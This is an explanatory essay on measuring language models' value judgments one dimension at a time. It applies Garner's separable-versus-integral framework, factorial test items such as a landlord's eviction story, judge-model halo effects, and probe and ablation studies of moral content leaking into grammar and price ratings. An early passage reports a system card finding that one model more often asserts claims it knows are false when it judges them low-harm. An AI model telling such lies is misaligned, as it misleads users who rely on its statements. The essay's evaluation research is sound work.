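# Testing whether a language model's value judgments can be measured one dimension at a time

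## What separable and integral dimensions are, and why per-dimension scores depend on the difference

Developers of large language models often score a model's values separately, with one score for honesty, say, and another for harmlessness. Each of these values is a *dimension*, one respect in which someone can judge an act or an answer, and its score is a *per-dimension score*. Taking an honesty score at face value means assuming that an evaluator can measure a model's honesty without harm affecting the measurement. Psychologists have faced the same problem with sight and hearing since the 1950s. They distinguish *separable* dimensions, which a person can judge one at a time, from *integral* ones, which a person cannot, and they have developed experiments to tell the two apart.

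Suppose a model scores 82.5% for honesty and 90% for harmlessness, and a hospital wants to know whether the honesty score would hold if the harm at stake in the test items changed. That depends on whether the model's honesty varies with the harm a lie would do. In this invented example, the model answers honestly in 95% of the items where a lie would do serious harm and in 70% of those where it would do little. The same model would then score 82.5% on a test with equal numbers of both, but 72.5% on a test in which nine out of ten items are low-harm.

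Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert claims it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do, when it judges those claims to be low-harm. This finding is about conduct, and two different explanations would produce the same honesty score. The model could recognise every lie as a lie and still tell the low-harm ones, so that harm affects only its decision about what to do. Or it could fail to see a harmless falsehood as dishonest in the first place.

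### How evaluators produce per-dimension scores

Many evaluations derive from Askell and colleagues' 2021 proposal to count an AI system as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, summarise the three parts roughly as follows: a helpful model gives useful and relevant assistance, an honest one tells the truth and admits its limits, and a harmless one avoids biased, offensive or unethical content.

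The simplest way to turn these words into scores is to write separate test items for each. Anthropic, for example, sends its models harmful requests in one test and asks them factual questions in another. Neither test shows how truthful the model would be on the other test's items.

When answers are too open-ended for an answer key, the evaluator writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and gives it to a *judge model*, a language model that scores another model's answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes two methods. The judge can assess each criterion separately, or read the whole rubric at once and return a verdict on each criterion. The study assesses criteria separately in its main runs because human raters who score all the criteria together tend to show halo, meaning their scores on different criteria correlate more than the work warrants.

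Judge models also score whole conversations. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that does this, and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor model acts out a scenario with the model under test, and a judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 scenario instructions. The nonprofit Meridian Labs has since taken over development, and its *Inspect Petri* comes with more than 170 scenario instructions.

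The audit in the September system card was larger, with about 4,100 sessions for each model. A judge scored every transcript on several dozen dimensions, even irrelevant ones. For example, a conversation about personal finance gets a score for political propaganda. Anthropic therefore cautions that the absolute scores on some dimensions reflect the mix of scenarios, and that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

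Comparing models is safer, but the result can still depend on the test's mix of harm levels. Suppose a second invented model is honest 80% of the time, whatever the harm. It scores lower than the first model on the evenly mixed test (80 to 82.5) but higher on the mostly low-harm test (80 to 72.5). The ranking flips even though both models take the same test each time, because harm affects the first model's honesty but not the second's.

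### Garner's definitions

Algom and Fitousi (2016), in *Half a century of research on garner interference and the separability-integrality distinction*, credit the psychologist Wendell Garner with the accepted definition of separable and integral dimensions. The evidence comes from people sorting items by one dimension as fast as they can, while a second dimension stays fixed, varies in step with the first or varies independently of it. By Garner's definition, as restated in *Circle size and diameter tilt* (Potts, Melara and Marks, 1998), two dimensions are separable if people can attend to either one alone, so that the other neither slows them down nor helps them. The dimensions are integral if selective attention fails, so that independent variation in the irrelevant dimension hurts performance (*Garner interference*) and correlated variation improves it (*redundancy gain*).

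Colour and shape are the usual example of a separable pair, because people can attend to either one at will (Burns, 2016, *Garner Interference Is Not Solely Driven By Stimulus Uncertainty*). Pitch and loudness are integral. In *The Distinction Between Integral And Separable Dimensions*, Grau and Kemler Nelson (1988) chose tones whose perceived pitch stayed constant when the loudness changed, and whose perceived loudness stayed constant when the pitch changed. Listeners still sorted the tones faster when pitch and loudness varied together, and slower when the irrelevant dimension varied independently.

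Researchers had been classifying pairs of dimensions by which distance formula best fitted people's similarity ratings, and then using the classification to explain the fit. Hyman and Well complained about this circular reasoning in 1967, and Burns (2014), in *The Many Faces of Garner Interference*, traces Garner's wish for more than one kind of evidence to their complaint. If two items differ by x on one dimension and by y on the other, both formulas have the form d = (xⁿ + yⁿ)^(1/n). With n = 1, the differences add up, so gaps of 3 and 4 make a distance of 7. This "city-block" distance suits separable dimensions, which people compare one by one. With n = 2, the result is the ordinary straight-line distance, 5, which stays the same if the axes are rotated. It suits integral dimensions, which people perceive as an overall impression with no special axes. To avoid the circularity, Garner and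 Felfoldy proposed in 1970 that integral dimensions should pass several tests: straight-line distance, redundancy gain and interference.

Pitch and loudness pass all three tests of integrality. Grau and Kemler Nelson then tested whether listeners have special access to pitch and loudness, as opposed to mixtures of them, by re-running the sorting task with the axes rotated. Interference was lowest on the original axes, so integral dimensions can be psychologically real. If honesty and harm turned out to be integral for some model, the model could still have a notion of honesty, but its judgments of honesty would shift with the harm in the items.

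### Degree and direction

Few pairs of dimensions are purely separable or purely integral. Roger Shepard, one of the psychologists who first drew the distinction, suspected in 1964 that it was a continuum. Even the textbook separable pair can show some interaction. *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness* (2026) cites work by Smart and Szafir that found significant interactions among shape, size and colour in scatterplots. Potts and colleagues object that a continuum does little more than restate the data, since one pair of dimensions can behave differently in different arrangements. Hyman and Well had already shown this with brightness and saturation, finding that people could attend to either one selectively once each had its own colour chip.

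The experiments by Potts and colleagues make the same point with circles and lines, and also show that one dimension can intrude on another without the reverse being true. People saw a large or small circle with a tilted line inside it, and sorted the figures by size or by tilt. When the line touched the circle's edge, changes in size disturbed judgments of tilt, but changes in tilt did not affect judgments of size. When the line stopped short of the edge, there was no interference in either direction. A pair of dimensions is *asymmetric* when A intrudes on B but B does not intrude on A. Harm and honesty could well be such a pair. If only harm intrudes on the other, a harmlessness score could be interpreted on its own, but an honesty score would need a note on how harmful the items were.

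Some language models may show an asymmetry between moral goodness and grammaticality, though these are not two moral dimensions. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya) reports that in some models the representation of whether a sentence is grammatical depends too heavily, by human standards, on whether its content is morally good. A later version (2026) gives figures for Gemma-2-9b-Instruct, a small open-weight model. In layers 3 to 11, moral content shifted the model's internal reading of grammaticality (p below .01 in every layer), while grammar had no detectable effect on its internal reading of morality. This difference may only reflect a weak grammar signal, because in those same layers grammar had no detectable effect on the reading of grammaticality either.

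### Five places where two dimensions can become joined

When an honesty score changes with harm, the link may come from the concepts, the model's internal representation, its decision rule, the judge model, or the population of models being compared. A test for one of these sources can miss a link that comes from another.

The definitions of two dimensions need checking before any experiment on a model, because no experiment can separate dimensions that are linked by definition. Garner's logical criterion for integrality was that one dimension cannot exist without some level of the other, as no colour has brightness without some saturation. That is not enough by itself, since, as Burns points out, every parallelogram has both a size and an angle and people judge the two separately. A definition that rules out a combination of levels is a more serious problem. Many lies harm the people who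 believe them, but if an evaluator counts being deceived as a harm, a harmless lie becomes impossible by definition. Huang and colleagues show how loosely researchers use the word "honesty". For some it means that a model answers what it knows and admits what it does not. Others add that it should not flatter the user or spread misinformation, which is already close to harmlessness. Under the narrower meaning, honest and dishonest statements can each be harmful or harmless, so white lies are possible and so are hurtful truths, such as distressing medical news. An evaluator can test the definitions by trying to write *factorial items*, which combine every level of honesty with every level of harm, and seeing whether human raters recognise the combinations.

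Even when two concepts are separable by definition, a model may mix them internally. As it processes a text, it computes activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to produce an answer, and these could represent a harmful text as a more dishonest one. Researchers look for this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a concept off the activations, and with interventions, in which they alter the activations and measure what else changes. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes on open-weight models, one for each category of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty. Each probe identifies a direction in the activations, and the average similarity between the six directions was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1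 means identical. The average for a matched set of non-moral concepts was 0.013. The six moral directions were therefore distinct but partly overlapping. Their similarity alone can't show whether the overlap affects the model's answers.

A model can also represent a dimension accurately but apply a biased decision rule to it. It might register exactly how misleading a statement is, yet use a higher threshold for calling it dishonest when nobody gets hurt. Garner interference alone can't show whether dimensions are linked in perception or in the decision. Potts and colleagues note, following F. Gregory Ashby's work, that either link can produce it. *General recognition theory* (GRT) is designed to separate the two. *Identifiability and testability in GRT with Individual Differences* (2016) describes how the theory models each impression as a point in a noisy internal space, and the decision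 as a boundary that divides this space into regions, one for each response. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) instead keeps the moral decision fixed and varies the answer labels, wordings and order of options to estimate how much of a verdict comes from the model's stance and how much from the format.

The judge model may also mix dimensions together. Even if the model under test keeps honesty and harm separate, a judge that has just read a harmful transcript may give it a lower honesty score because of the harm. Researchers can check for this by giving the judge transcripts whose true standing on each dimension is already known. Correlations among the judge's scores are poor evidence by themselves, because the qualities being scored may really occur together. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audited 12 judge models that scored student essays. The raw correlations among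 each judge's sub-scores ranged from .48 to .79, mostly because good essays tend to be good in several ways at once. After the study fitted a statistical model to account for this, the average correlation fell to .264.

The same caution applies to correlations across models. If developers who train hard for honesty also train hard for harmlessness, the two scores will rise and fall together across models, even if each model judges the two separately. Height and vocabulary are similarly correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age. Factor analysis and similar methods describe the group, so they can help determine whether a leaderboard needs one column or two, but not how a particular model makes its judgments.

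### What researchers have tried on language models

As of early December 2026, searches of preprints and the wider web found no study that runs Garner's tasks on a language model's moral judgments or fits general recognition theory to them. The evidence that these methods work comes from studies of people, mostly judging sights and sounds. The case for using them on a model's values is an argument from that evidence, with some support from related work.

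The tests most similar to Garner's tasks are versions of the Stroop test, in which a person names the colour of the ink while the word spells a different colour. *CogBattery* (2026) gave a text version to language models. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% when word and colour agreed to 55.5% when they conflicted, while people's fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. On the conflicting items, models answered with the distracting word 37.6% of the time and people 4.2%, though the gap was much smaller for models with 27 billion parameters or more. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) gave 11 models words with newly assigned meanings and found that the more strongly a model favoured a word's usual meaning, the more that meaning interfered. Both studies show that irrelevant content can interfere with a model's answers, but neither used moral content.

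The closest work to general recognition theory uses its one-dimensional ancestor, signal detection theory. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) treats unsafe requests as the signal and a refusal as the response "signal present". It estimates separately how well a model tells unsafe requests from safe ones and how readily it refuses overall, and finds that system prompts affect the readiness to refuse more. Because the method covers only one dimension, it cannot show whether a second dimension affects judgments on the first.

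Two studies from November 2026 concern moral content but address other questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether models' preferences among moral values are transitive, meaning that a model that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examines the internals of 14 models to find what distinguishes moral judgments from judgments by other standards, such as prudence. Its most tightly controlled items are 35 pairs that keep the scenario and the verb fixed and change only who bears the consequence, which in most pairs turns a prudential matter into a moral one. The median model gave moral words more probability for the moral member of a pair 84% of the time. A Garner test would need items this well controlled, but with harm and honesty varied instead. It would also need a substitute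 for reaction time, because a text version leaves out the timing, as *CogBattery* notes of its own tasks.

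## Writing items that vary one dimension at a time, and what ratings of them show

Most tests of whether harm affects judgments of honesty start with factorial items, which cover all four combinations of honest or deceptive and harmful or harmless. Test sets that don't cross the two dimensions tend to contain mostly harmful lies and harmless truths, because these combinations are more common. Suppose 80% of the deceptive items in such a set are harmful and 80% of the honest ones are harmless. A model that ignores honesty and labels every harmful item deceptive and every harmless item honest would score 80%. On a set with equal numbers of all four combinations, it would score 50%, the same as guessing.

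### Crossing harm with honesty

Here is an invented scenario. Mara manages a block of flats. She ends a tenant's lease so that her nephew can move in, and the tenant asks her why. The scenario then continues in one of four ways:

| | Low harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | She says that her nephew needs the flat. The tenant finds a similar flat within the week. | She says that her nephew needs the flat. The tenant sleeps in his car for the winter. |
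| **Deceptive** | She says that the owner needs the flat. The tenant finds a similar flat within the week. | She says that the owner needs the flat. The tenant sleeps in his car for the winter. |

The honest and deceptive versions differ by two words, and the descriptions of the two outcomes are equally long. All four combinations make sense because the harm comes from the eviction, which happens whatever Mara says. If the lie caused the harm, the honest, high-harm version would need a different story.

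This arrangement tests whether harm in the background affects a judgment of honesty, but not whether a model excuses a lie because the lie does little damage, which is closer to the low-harm falsehoods in Anthropic's system card. A second set of items could put the harm in the consequences of the statement. For example, a man asks a friend about his novel, which she thinks is bad, and she either says so or praises it. Either answer could leave him unbothered or lead to a long depression, but the truth would hurt him immediately, while the praise would hurt him only after publishers rejected the book. That difference in timing makes the versions harder to match, and an evaluator would probably want both kinds of set.

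Suppose a model rates Mara's honesty from −10 to +10. It gives the honest versions 9 when harm is low and 7 when it is high, and the deceptive versions −5 and −9. Replacing the truth with a lie lowers the rating by 14 points at low harm and 16 at high harm, an average of 15. Raising the harm lowers it by 2 points when Mara is honest and 4 when she lies, an average of 3. This average should be zero if harm does not affect the model's honesty ratings. The difference between 2 and 4 is an interaction: harm affects the rating more when Mara lies. Asking the model to rate harm on the same four versions shows whether honesty also affects its harm ratings.

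Results from a single scenario may reflect something peculiar to evictions, so an evaluator needs many scenarios, each in all four versions. The evaluator should show the versions separately so that raters don't compare them. The same items can later serve as trials in Garner's sorting tasks.

### Checking the items

Human raters should confirm that the items vary as intended. Ideally one group rates honesty and another rates harm, so that no one's answer to one question affects their answer to the other. The honest versions should then get the same honesty ratings at both levels of harm. If they don't, the items may be faulty or the raters may be letting harm affect their judgments of honesty, and the ratings alone can't show which. In Mara's case, it helps that the text gives her real reason, so the evaluator can check from the story itself whether she told the truth. Harm has no such standard,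 so the evaluator has to rely on people's ratings of it.

Versions matched for length can still differ in wording. Mara's honest versions mention her nephew twice and the deceptive ones only once, so a model could get every item right by detecting the repeated phrase. Calling him "her sister's son" the second time removes that cue. In half of the scenarios, the owner should be the real reason and the nephew the false one, so that neither word marks a lie. Computing each version's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to a model, is also useful because a model may rate odd sentences lower on any scale.

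The two dimensions also need to be equally difficult to judge. A winter in a car is easier to notice than a false reason for an eviction. If harm then affected judgments of honesty but not the reverse, the cause could simply be that the harm was more noticeable. To check, the evaluator can have raters or the model judge each dimension while the other stays fixed. If accuracy is 95% for harm and 80% for honesty, the evaluator should make the more and less harmful outcomes more similar until the figures match, perhaps by replacing the winter in a car with a month on a friend's sofa.

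### When one dimension looks like a kind of the other

Honesty is easier to separate from harm than fairness is. A manager who gives the whole bonus to one of two equally good workers treats the other unfairly and leaves her worse off. If an evaluator counts every unfair loss as a harm, no item can vary fairness alone.

One partial way to separate fairness from harm is to keep the total loss constant and change only who bears it. A manager who must cut ten hours of paid work could take five from each of two workers or all ten from one. The hours lost are the same, but raters may see more harm in the second case because the one worker may no longer be able to pay the rent. The items isolate fairness only if raters see both cases as equally harmful.

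One school of moral psychology thinks this problem extends beyond fairness. On the *dyadic account*, people judge an act by how closely it resembles a template in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. What matters is perceived harm, which people sense quickly and by degrees, and the victim may be a person, a soul or a nation. People can value loyalty, purity or fairness, but a breach of these values seems immoral only to the extent that it seems to hurt someone. People also tend to see harm in an act once it seems wrong. Defenders of the account point to experiments in which participants did not believe researchers' assurances that an act, such as consensual incest, had no bad consequences.

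If the dyadic account is right, people will probably see more harm in Mara's lie than in her honest answer, even when the outcome for the tenant is the same. Item writers then could not hold perceived harm constant just by stating the same outcome in both items. They would have to measure perceived harm and adjust the outcomes until the ratings matched.

The account is a theory of what makes acts seem immoral, and it does not imply that people need to think about harm to recognise a lie. The question "Did Mara tell the truth?" could therefore be separable from harm even if "How wrong was her answer?" is not. An evaluator who reports an honesty score should decide which of the two questions it represents, because a model could pass a separability test on the first and fail it on the second.

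### Evidence that people judge some wrongs differently

Pluralists think people judge different kinds of wrongdoing in different ways. Rottman and Young (2019) tested this in *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm* by varying the "dose" of an offence. If all moral judgment rests on one quantity, a larger dose should make an offence worse by about the same amount in every domain. They expected purity to be an exception, since people often treat a trace of contamination as almost as bad as a lot of it.

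Their method is a useful model for writing factorial items. They wrote pairs of harmful and impure acts and gave both acts in each pair the same modifiers. For example, a hunter killed either two deer or 50, and a vandal drew graffiti on either two churches or 50. The two kinds of act were about equally wrong overall, so a difference in severity could not explain the results. In the first experiment, 177 American adults rated wrongness from 0 to 100. A higher dose raised ratings by 14.6 points for harmful acts but only 4.2 for impure ones. In the second experiment, with 81 people, the increases were 12.0 and 2.9 points.

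A preregistered third experiment used new items with very small doses. In one item, someone sprayed a hazardous chemical into a residential area, and in another, someone sprayed cow's blood onto a crucifix. The amount was either one particle or a fluid ounce. The gap was smaller among these 168 people, at 9.4 points against 4.4, but still statistically significant.

This counts against the simplest version of the idea that people weigh every wrong on the same scale. But in the second experiment, people also saw harm in the purity items, rating them 55 out of 100 for harmfulness on average, compared with 68 for the harm items. They rated the harm items 51 for impurity. The two sets differed in emphasis, and neither varied one dimension alone. A defender of the dyadic account could also reply that perceived harm rises less steeply with dose for impure acts. Rottman and Young collected harm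 ratings in two of the experiments, but they averaged these over the two doses in their item analysis, so it does not test this reply. Their data are public, so someone else could test it. They call their evidence "not definitive", because dose had some effect on judgments of purity and the difference may be one of degree.

This result makes it less likely that attempts to measure one value at a time will fail because the values themselves aren't distinct, at least for harm and purity in people. It gives no direct evidence about fairness or honesty. A similar experiment could compare one lie with 50 lies and a small loss with a large one. If people or a model responded differently to the number of lies than to the size of the loss, that would be some evidence that dishonesty is more than a form of harm.

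### Moral content in ratings of grammar and price

*Value Entanglement* comes closest to applying this kind of design to language models on a large scale. It crosses morality with grammar and with price, pairs that people have little trouble separating, and it shows what well-crossed items can reveal. Grammar and price are not moral dimensions, so the paper cannot show whether models separate harm from honesty.

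The study began with 17 actions that ranged from donating a kidney to a stranger to planning an attack on a crowded venue. The researchers wrote each action in four versions, with grammatical errors increasing from none to four or more, which gave 68 sentences. For a second set of 68, they added a morally irrelevant object at four price levels. The person donating a kidney, for instance, notices a nurse's watch, which may be a $25 Casio or a Patek Philippe worth tens of thousands of dollars.

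Two separate groups of 67 native English speakers rated the first set, one group for morality and the other for grammar. After exclusions, each average rating came from 41 people. Across the 68 sentences, the grammar and morality ratings had a correlation of .05, so they were almost unrelated. For the second set, the researchers used retail prices as the standard, and these also had a correlation of .05 with moral ratings.

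The human ratings also exposed a faulty item. The researchers counted "I sell counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients" as containing one error, because they had changed "sold" to "sell". But the sentence is correct English, and people rated its grammar 8.56 on a scale from −10 to +10, slightly above the 8.21 they gave the original.

The models rated ten randomly chosen sentences at a time on a single dimension, and the researchers repeated this 100 times with new selections. The correlation between morality and grammar ratings was .46 for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model, .39 for the much larger Qwen2.5 72B, .40 for Gemma 3 27B and .33 for Gemma-2 9B. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically faultless sentence about a parent abandoning difficult children at a rest stop, while people had rated its grammar 8.22.

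The table below gives correlations for eight of the more than 30 models in the study. If a model judged each dimension accurately and separately, its correlations would be high in the first and third columns and near zero in the other two.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Grammar ratings and human morality ratings | Price ratings and actual price | Price ratings and morality ratings |
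|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | .72 | .45 | .30 | .73 |
| Gemma 3 4B | .80 | .41 | .03 | .89 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .80 | .40 | .81 | .14 |
| Qwen3 32B | .95 | .04 | .54 | .34 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | .96 | .09 | .61 | .46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | .96 | .08 | .78 | .28 |
| GPT-5.4 | .96 | .07 | .95 | .03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .98 | .06 | .94 | .00 |

Morality affected Gemma 3 27B's grammar ratings but hardly affected its price ratings, and the reverse was true for Qwen3 32B. A model that rates one pair of dimensions independently may therefore still conflate another pair, so an evaluator has to test each pair separately.

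The effects were weaker in closed models. In the main analysis, no closed model had a significant correlation between morality and grammar, and only two small ones, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had one between morality and price. However, the appendix reports a correlation of .56 between human morality ratings and the grammar ratings of GPT-3.5, an older closed model. All of these models are older than the strongest ones in use in December 2026. Since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 already separated these dimensions almost perfectly, newer models from the same developers may well do so too. Harm and honesty would still be untested, and they are much closer in meaning than morality and grammar.

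### Why the distortion runs one way

Morality distorted the ratings of other dimensions, but not the reverse. Qwen2.5 7B's morality ratings correlated at .97 with people's morality ratings and at about .05 with people's grammar ratings, which is close to the human figure. *Value Entanglement* suggests that training may emphasize moral judgment more.

Unequal difficulty is another possible explanation. The actions include some of the best and worst things a person can do, and raters agreed about morality more than about grammar (.82 against .66 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement). The study did not match the two dimensions for difficulty, so morality may have intruded partly because it was more striking. The same could happen with harm and honesty if the harmful outcomes were dramatic and the lies were subtle.

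Price raises a similar problem. The models whose price ratings followed morality most closely were also among the least accurate at rating price. They may have lacked information about what the objects cost and relied on the tone of the sentence instead, or the moral content may have overridden the information they had. We can't tell which from the ratings alone, but an experiment on the models' activations, described below, supports the second explanation for at least one model.

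The researchers also tested whether rarity or pleasantness could explain the correlations. Rarity could not, since the correlation between morality and grammar ratings in Qwen2.5 7B was still .49 after they adjusted for perplexity. To test pleasantness, they wrote morally neutral items that ranged from the first warm day after winter to a dead rat behind a cupboard. In the 11 models that had mixed morality with grammar, pleasantness had an average correlation of .18 with grammar ratings, compared with .37 for morality.

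The results for price were less clear. Pleasantness correlated significantly with price ratings in 8 of 19 models, and in Qwen2.5 7B it correlated more strongly than morality did (.85 against .73). The researchers then wrote items in which morality and pleasantness varied more independently. On these items, Qwen2.5 7B's morality and price ratings still correlated at .46 after adjustment for pleasantness. Morality therefore seems to affect price ratings independently of pleasantness, but some of the models' errors about price probably come from a general evaluation of items as good or bad.

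The correlations depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers told the models to reason step by step before rating, the correlation with grammar was no longer significant in any of the 11 models, and the correlation with price stayed significant in only 4 of 19. Defining the dimension in the prompt helped less, with the grammar correlation still significant in 6 of 11 models and the price correlation in 5 of 19. Giving examples of good ratings mostly didn't help, and it raised Qwen2.5 7B's correlation between morality and grammar from .48 (.46 in the main text) to .72. An evaluator who finds that two dimensions are separable should therefore report whether the model reasoned first, because the result may not hold for ratings the same model gives without reasoning.

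### What happened inside the models

The researchers then looked for the same mixing in the models' activations. To find a direction for morality, they averaged the activations for 48 sentences about good actions and subtracted the average for 48 sentences about bad ones. If d is this difference scaled to length 1, and x is the activation vector for a new sentence, the sentence's moral score is the inner product d · x. In the same way, they built a grammar direction from correct and incorrect sentences and a price direction from expensive and cheap objects. They also confirmed that scores on these directions did not follow people's ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals.

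In Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammatical scores of the 68 sentences correlated most strongly at layer 21, at .75. The grammatical scores depended on both grammar and morality, and the moral scores only on morality. A weak grammar signal can't explain this one-way effect, as it might have in the Gemma-2 layers discussed in the previous section, because the grammar direction at layer 21 did register grammatical errors. Since .75 is the highest correlation at any layer, it overstates how closely the two scores are linked in the model as a whole.

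The correlation between price and moral scores was less consistent. It was positive in the early layers of three models, between .25 and .37, but strongly negative in some middle layers, reaching −.80 in Qwen2.5 7B. An evaluator who looked at a single layer could conclude that the model associates moral goodness with high prices or with low ones, depending on the layer. Both the moral–grammatical and the moral–price correlations also appeared in versions of the models that had only been through the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, so later training for helpful or harmless behaviour cannot be the only cause.

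To find out whether the moral direction affects the other ratings, the researchers used *ablation*, which removes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction:

x′ = x − α(d · x)d

Setting α = 1 removes the component along the direction. Setting α to 2 instead reverses the component's sign and keeps its size, so a sentence that scored as morally good now scores as equally bad. The researchers used α = 2 because α = 1 did not reliably change moral ratings.

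Reversing the moral direction in Qwen2.5 7B made its moral ratings worse, as expected. In the middle layers, their correlation with human ratings of a separate set of moral scenarios fell from .92 to .68. But the reversal also made the model better at judging grammar and price. The correlation between its price ratings and actual prices rose from .20 to .55 at the best layer. Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small 24B also got better at judging both. The reversal did not affect the models' ratings of properties unrelated to value.

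This is the study's strongest evidence that moral content interferes with the other judgments. It also suggests that Qwen2.5 7B contained more information about prices than its ratings had shown, since removing information could hardly have added any about prices.

It is less obvious why reversing the moral signal should help. Suppose a price rating is the sum of a price signal and some leaked moral signal. Removing the leak would leave only the price signal, but reversing it should produce an equally large error in the opposite direction. One possible explanation is that other layers also carry the moral signal, so reversing it in one layer cancels only part of the total. The researchers similarly suggest that morality may be represented redundantly, though they are not certain. They also warn against suppressing morality as a remedy, because that could damage a model's alignment in other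 ways. They suspect that the leak shares a cause with emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly elsewhere.

### Tying a value to a style, then breaking the tie

A factorial set keeps two dimensions unrelated from the start. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) instead paired a value with a surface feature and then reversed the pairing. They showed a model a series of choices by an imaginary user between two AI systems. For example, the user might always choose a system that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally. These choices would fit a preference for avoiding harm and a preference for formal language equally well. The model then had to predict the user's choice between a harm-avoiding system that writes informally and a justice-promoting one that writes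 formally.

The benchmark covers 11 values and 20 surface preferences, and its main score is the share of predictions that follow the value. The average across nine models was 0.30, so 70% of predictions followed the surface feature. Every model scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing, from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models came from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3 families, all of which are now old. Showing a model 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference.

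Poorly written items are unlikely to explain the models' difficulty. People who were told which value a user preferred predicted the intended choice in 91% of 200 trials. Models also did well when told which values the options represented, so they seem to have trouble inferring the value from the user's choices.

A low score on this benchmark is not evidence that values and style are integral for a model, because a model could recognise both perfectly and still predict choices from style. Doing so is not clearly a mistake, since the examples support either explanation, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-aligned choice is not always reasonable. When they instructed models to follow the deeper value, which removes the ambiguity, the average score rose only to 0.33.

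Step-by-step reasoning largely removed the influence of morality on grammar ratings, but it lowered the benchmark average from 0.30 to 0.25. The likely reason for the difference is that a rating prompt names the dimension to judge, so reasoning can keep the model on it. On the benchmark, the model has to work out which dimension matters, and its written reasoning often focused on the surface features.

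The same procedure would work with the four versions of Mara's story. The examples would show a user who approves of the honest, low-harm version and disapproves of the deceptive, high-harm one. The model would then predict whether the user prefers the version in which the tenant gets an honest answer and ends up in his car, or the one in which he is lied to and soon rehoused. Its choice would show whether it had attributed the user's approval to honesty or to low harm. Testing whether the model can judge honesty and harm independently would still require the factorial ratings.

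## Running Garner's classification tasks on a language model

Ratings of the four versions of Mara's story can show that a model judges her less honest when the tenant suffers more. Garner's tasks instead use the same four versions in different combinations to test whether the model gets worse at judging honesty when harm varies from one item to the next.

### The four conditions

In each trial, the model is given one version of the story and asked whether Mara gave the tenant her real reason. A block is a series of these trials.

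In the *baseline* condition, only honesty varies. One block mixes the honest and deceptive low-harm versions, and another mixes the two high-harm versions.

In the *correlated* condition, honesty and harm vary together. One block contains the honest, low-harm version and the deceptive, high-harm version, so the level of harm is enough to determine the answer. Another block pairs honesty with high harm and deception with low harm.

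In the *filtering* condition, all four versions appear equally often and in random order. Harm no longer predicts the answer, so the participant has to filter it out.

In the *condensation* condition, the answer depends on both dimensions. The evaluator might assign response A to the honest, low-harm and deceptive, high-harm versions, and response B to the other two. A participant who used only one dimension would score 50%. A rule such as "answer yes only if Mara lied and the tenant suffered badly" sounds more natural but is a weaker test, because a model that ignored harm and answered yes to every lie would still get three of the four versions right.

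The evaluator then repeats the first three conditions with harm as the judged dimension. Let the cost of a trial be its response time, its error rate or anything else that rises with difficulty. The three main measures are:

Garner interference = mean cost in filtering − mean cost in baseline

Redundancy gain = mean cost in baseline − mean cost in correlated

Congruity effect = mean cost of incongruent items − mean cost of congruent items

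Here, the honest, low-harm version and the deceptive, high-harm version are congruent, because the two dimensions are either both good or both bad. The other two versions are incongruent. For a measure that falls with difficulty, such as accuracy, the order of subtraction is reversed.

Condensation results are most informative when compared with filtering results. Burns describes experiments by Fifić and Townsend in which people had to combine two dimensions. People seemed to pool brightness and saturation, an integral pair, into one decision. With a separable pair, colour and the position of a line, they processed each dimension on its own and then combined the results. If honesty and harm are separable for a model, condensation should be much harder than filtering, because it takes two judgments instead of one. The difference should be smaller if they are integral.

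### What each kind of pair should produce

The numbers in this table are invented averages of reasoning tokens per trial. Reasoning tokens are the pieces of text a model writes while working towards an answer. In the asymmetric pair, harm interferes with judgments of honesty, but honesty does not interfere with judgments of harm.

| Type of pair | Judged dimension | Baseline | Correlated | Filtering | Interference | Redundancy gain |
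|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | Honesty | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Separable | Harm | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Integral | Honesty | 200 | 170 | 260 | 60 | 30 |
| Integral | Harm | 200 | 170 | 260 | 60 | 30 |
| Asymmetric | Honesty | 200 | 170 | 260 | 60 | 30 |
| Asymmetric | Harm | 200 | 170 | 200 | 0 | 30 |

The congruity effect is the difference in average token use between incongruent and congruent items in the filtering trials. If the model with the integral pair used 240 tokens on congruent items and 280 on incongruent ones, its filtering average would be 260 and its congruity effect 40.

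All the baselines in the table are equal because unequal difficulty alone could produce the asymmetric pattern. Burns cites experiments by Melara and Mounts in which the direction of interference between colours and words depended on whether the colours or the words were easier to tell apart.

Interference can also occur without a redundancy gain. Pomerantz and Garner found this with pairs of parentheses, each of which could face left or right. People could not attend to one parenthesis alone, but they did no better when the two varied together. They seem to have responded to whether the pair formed a closed shape. Moral items could have a similar problem. A lie that does serious harm may look like fraud, and a model that treats fraud as a single category would have trouble sorting the items by honesty alone.

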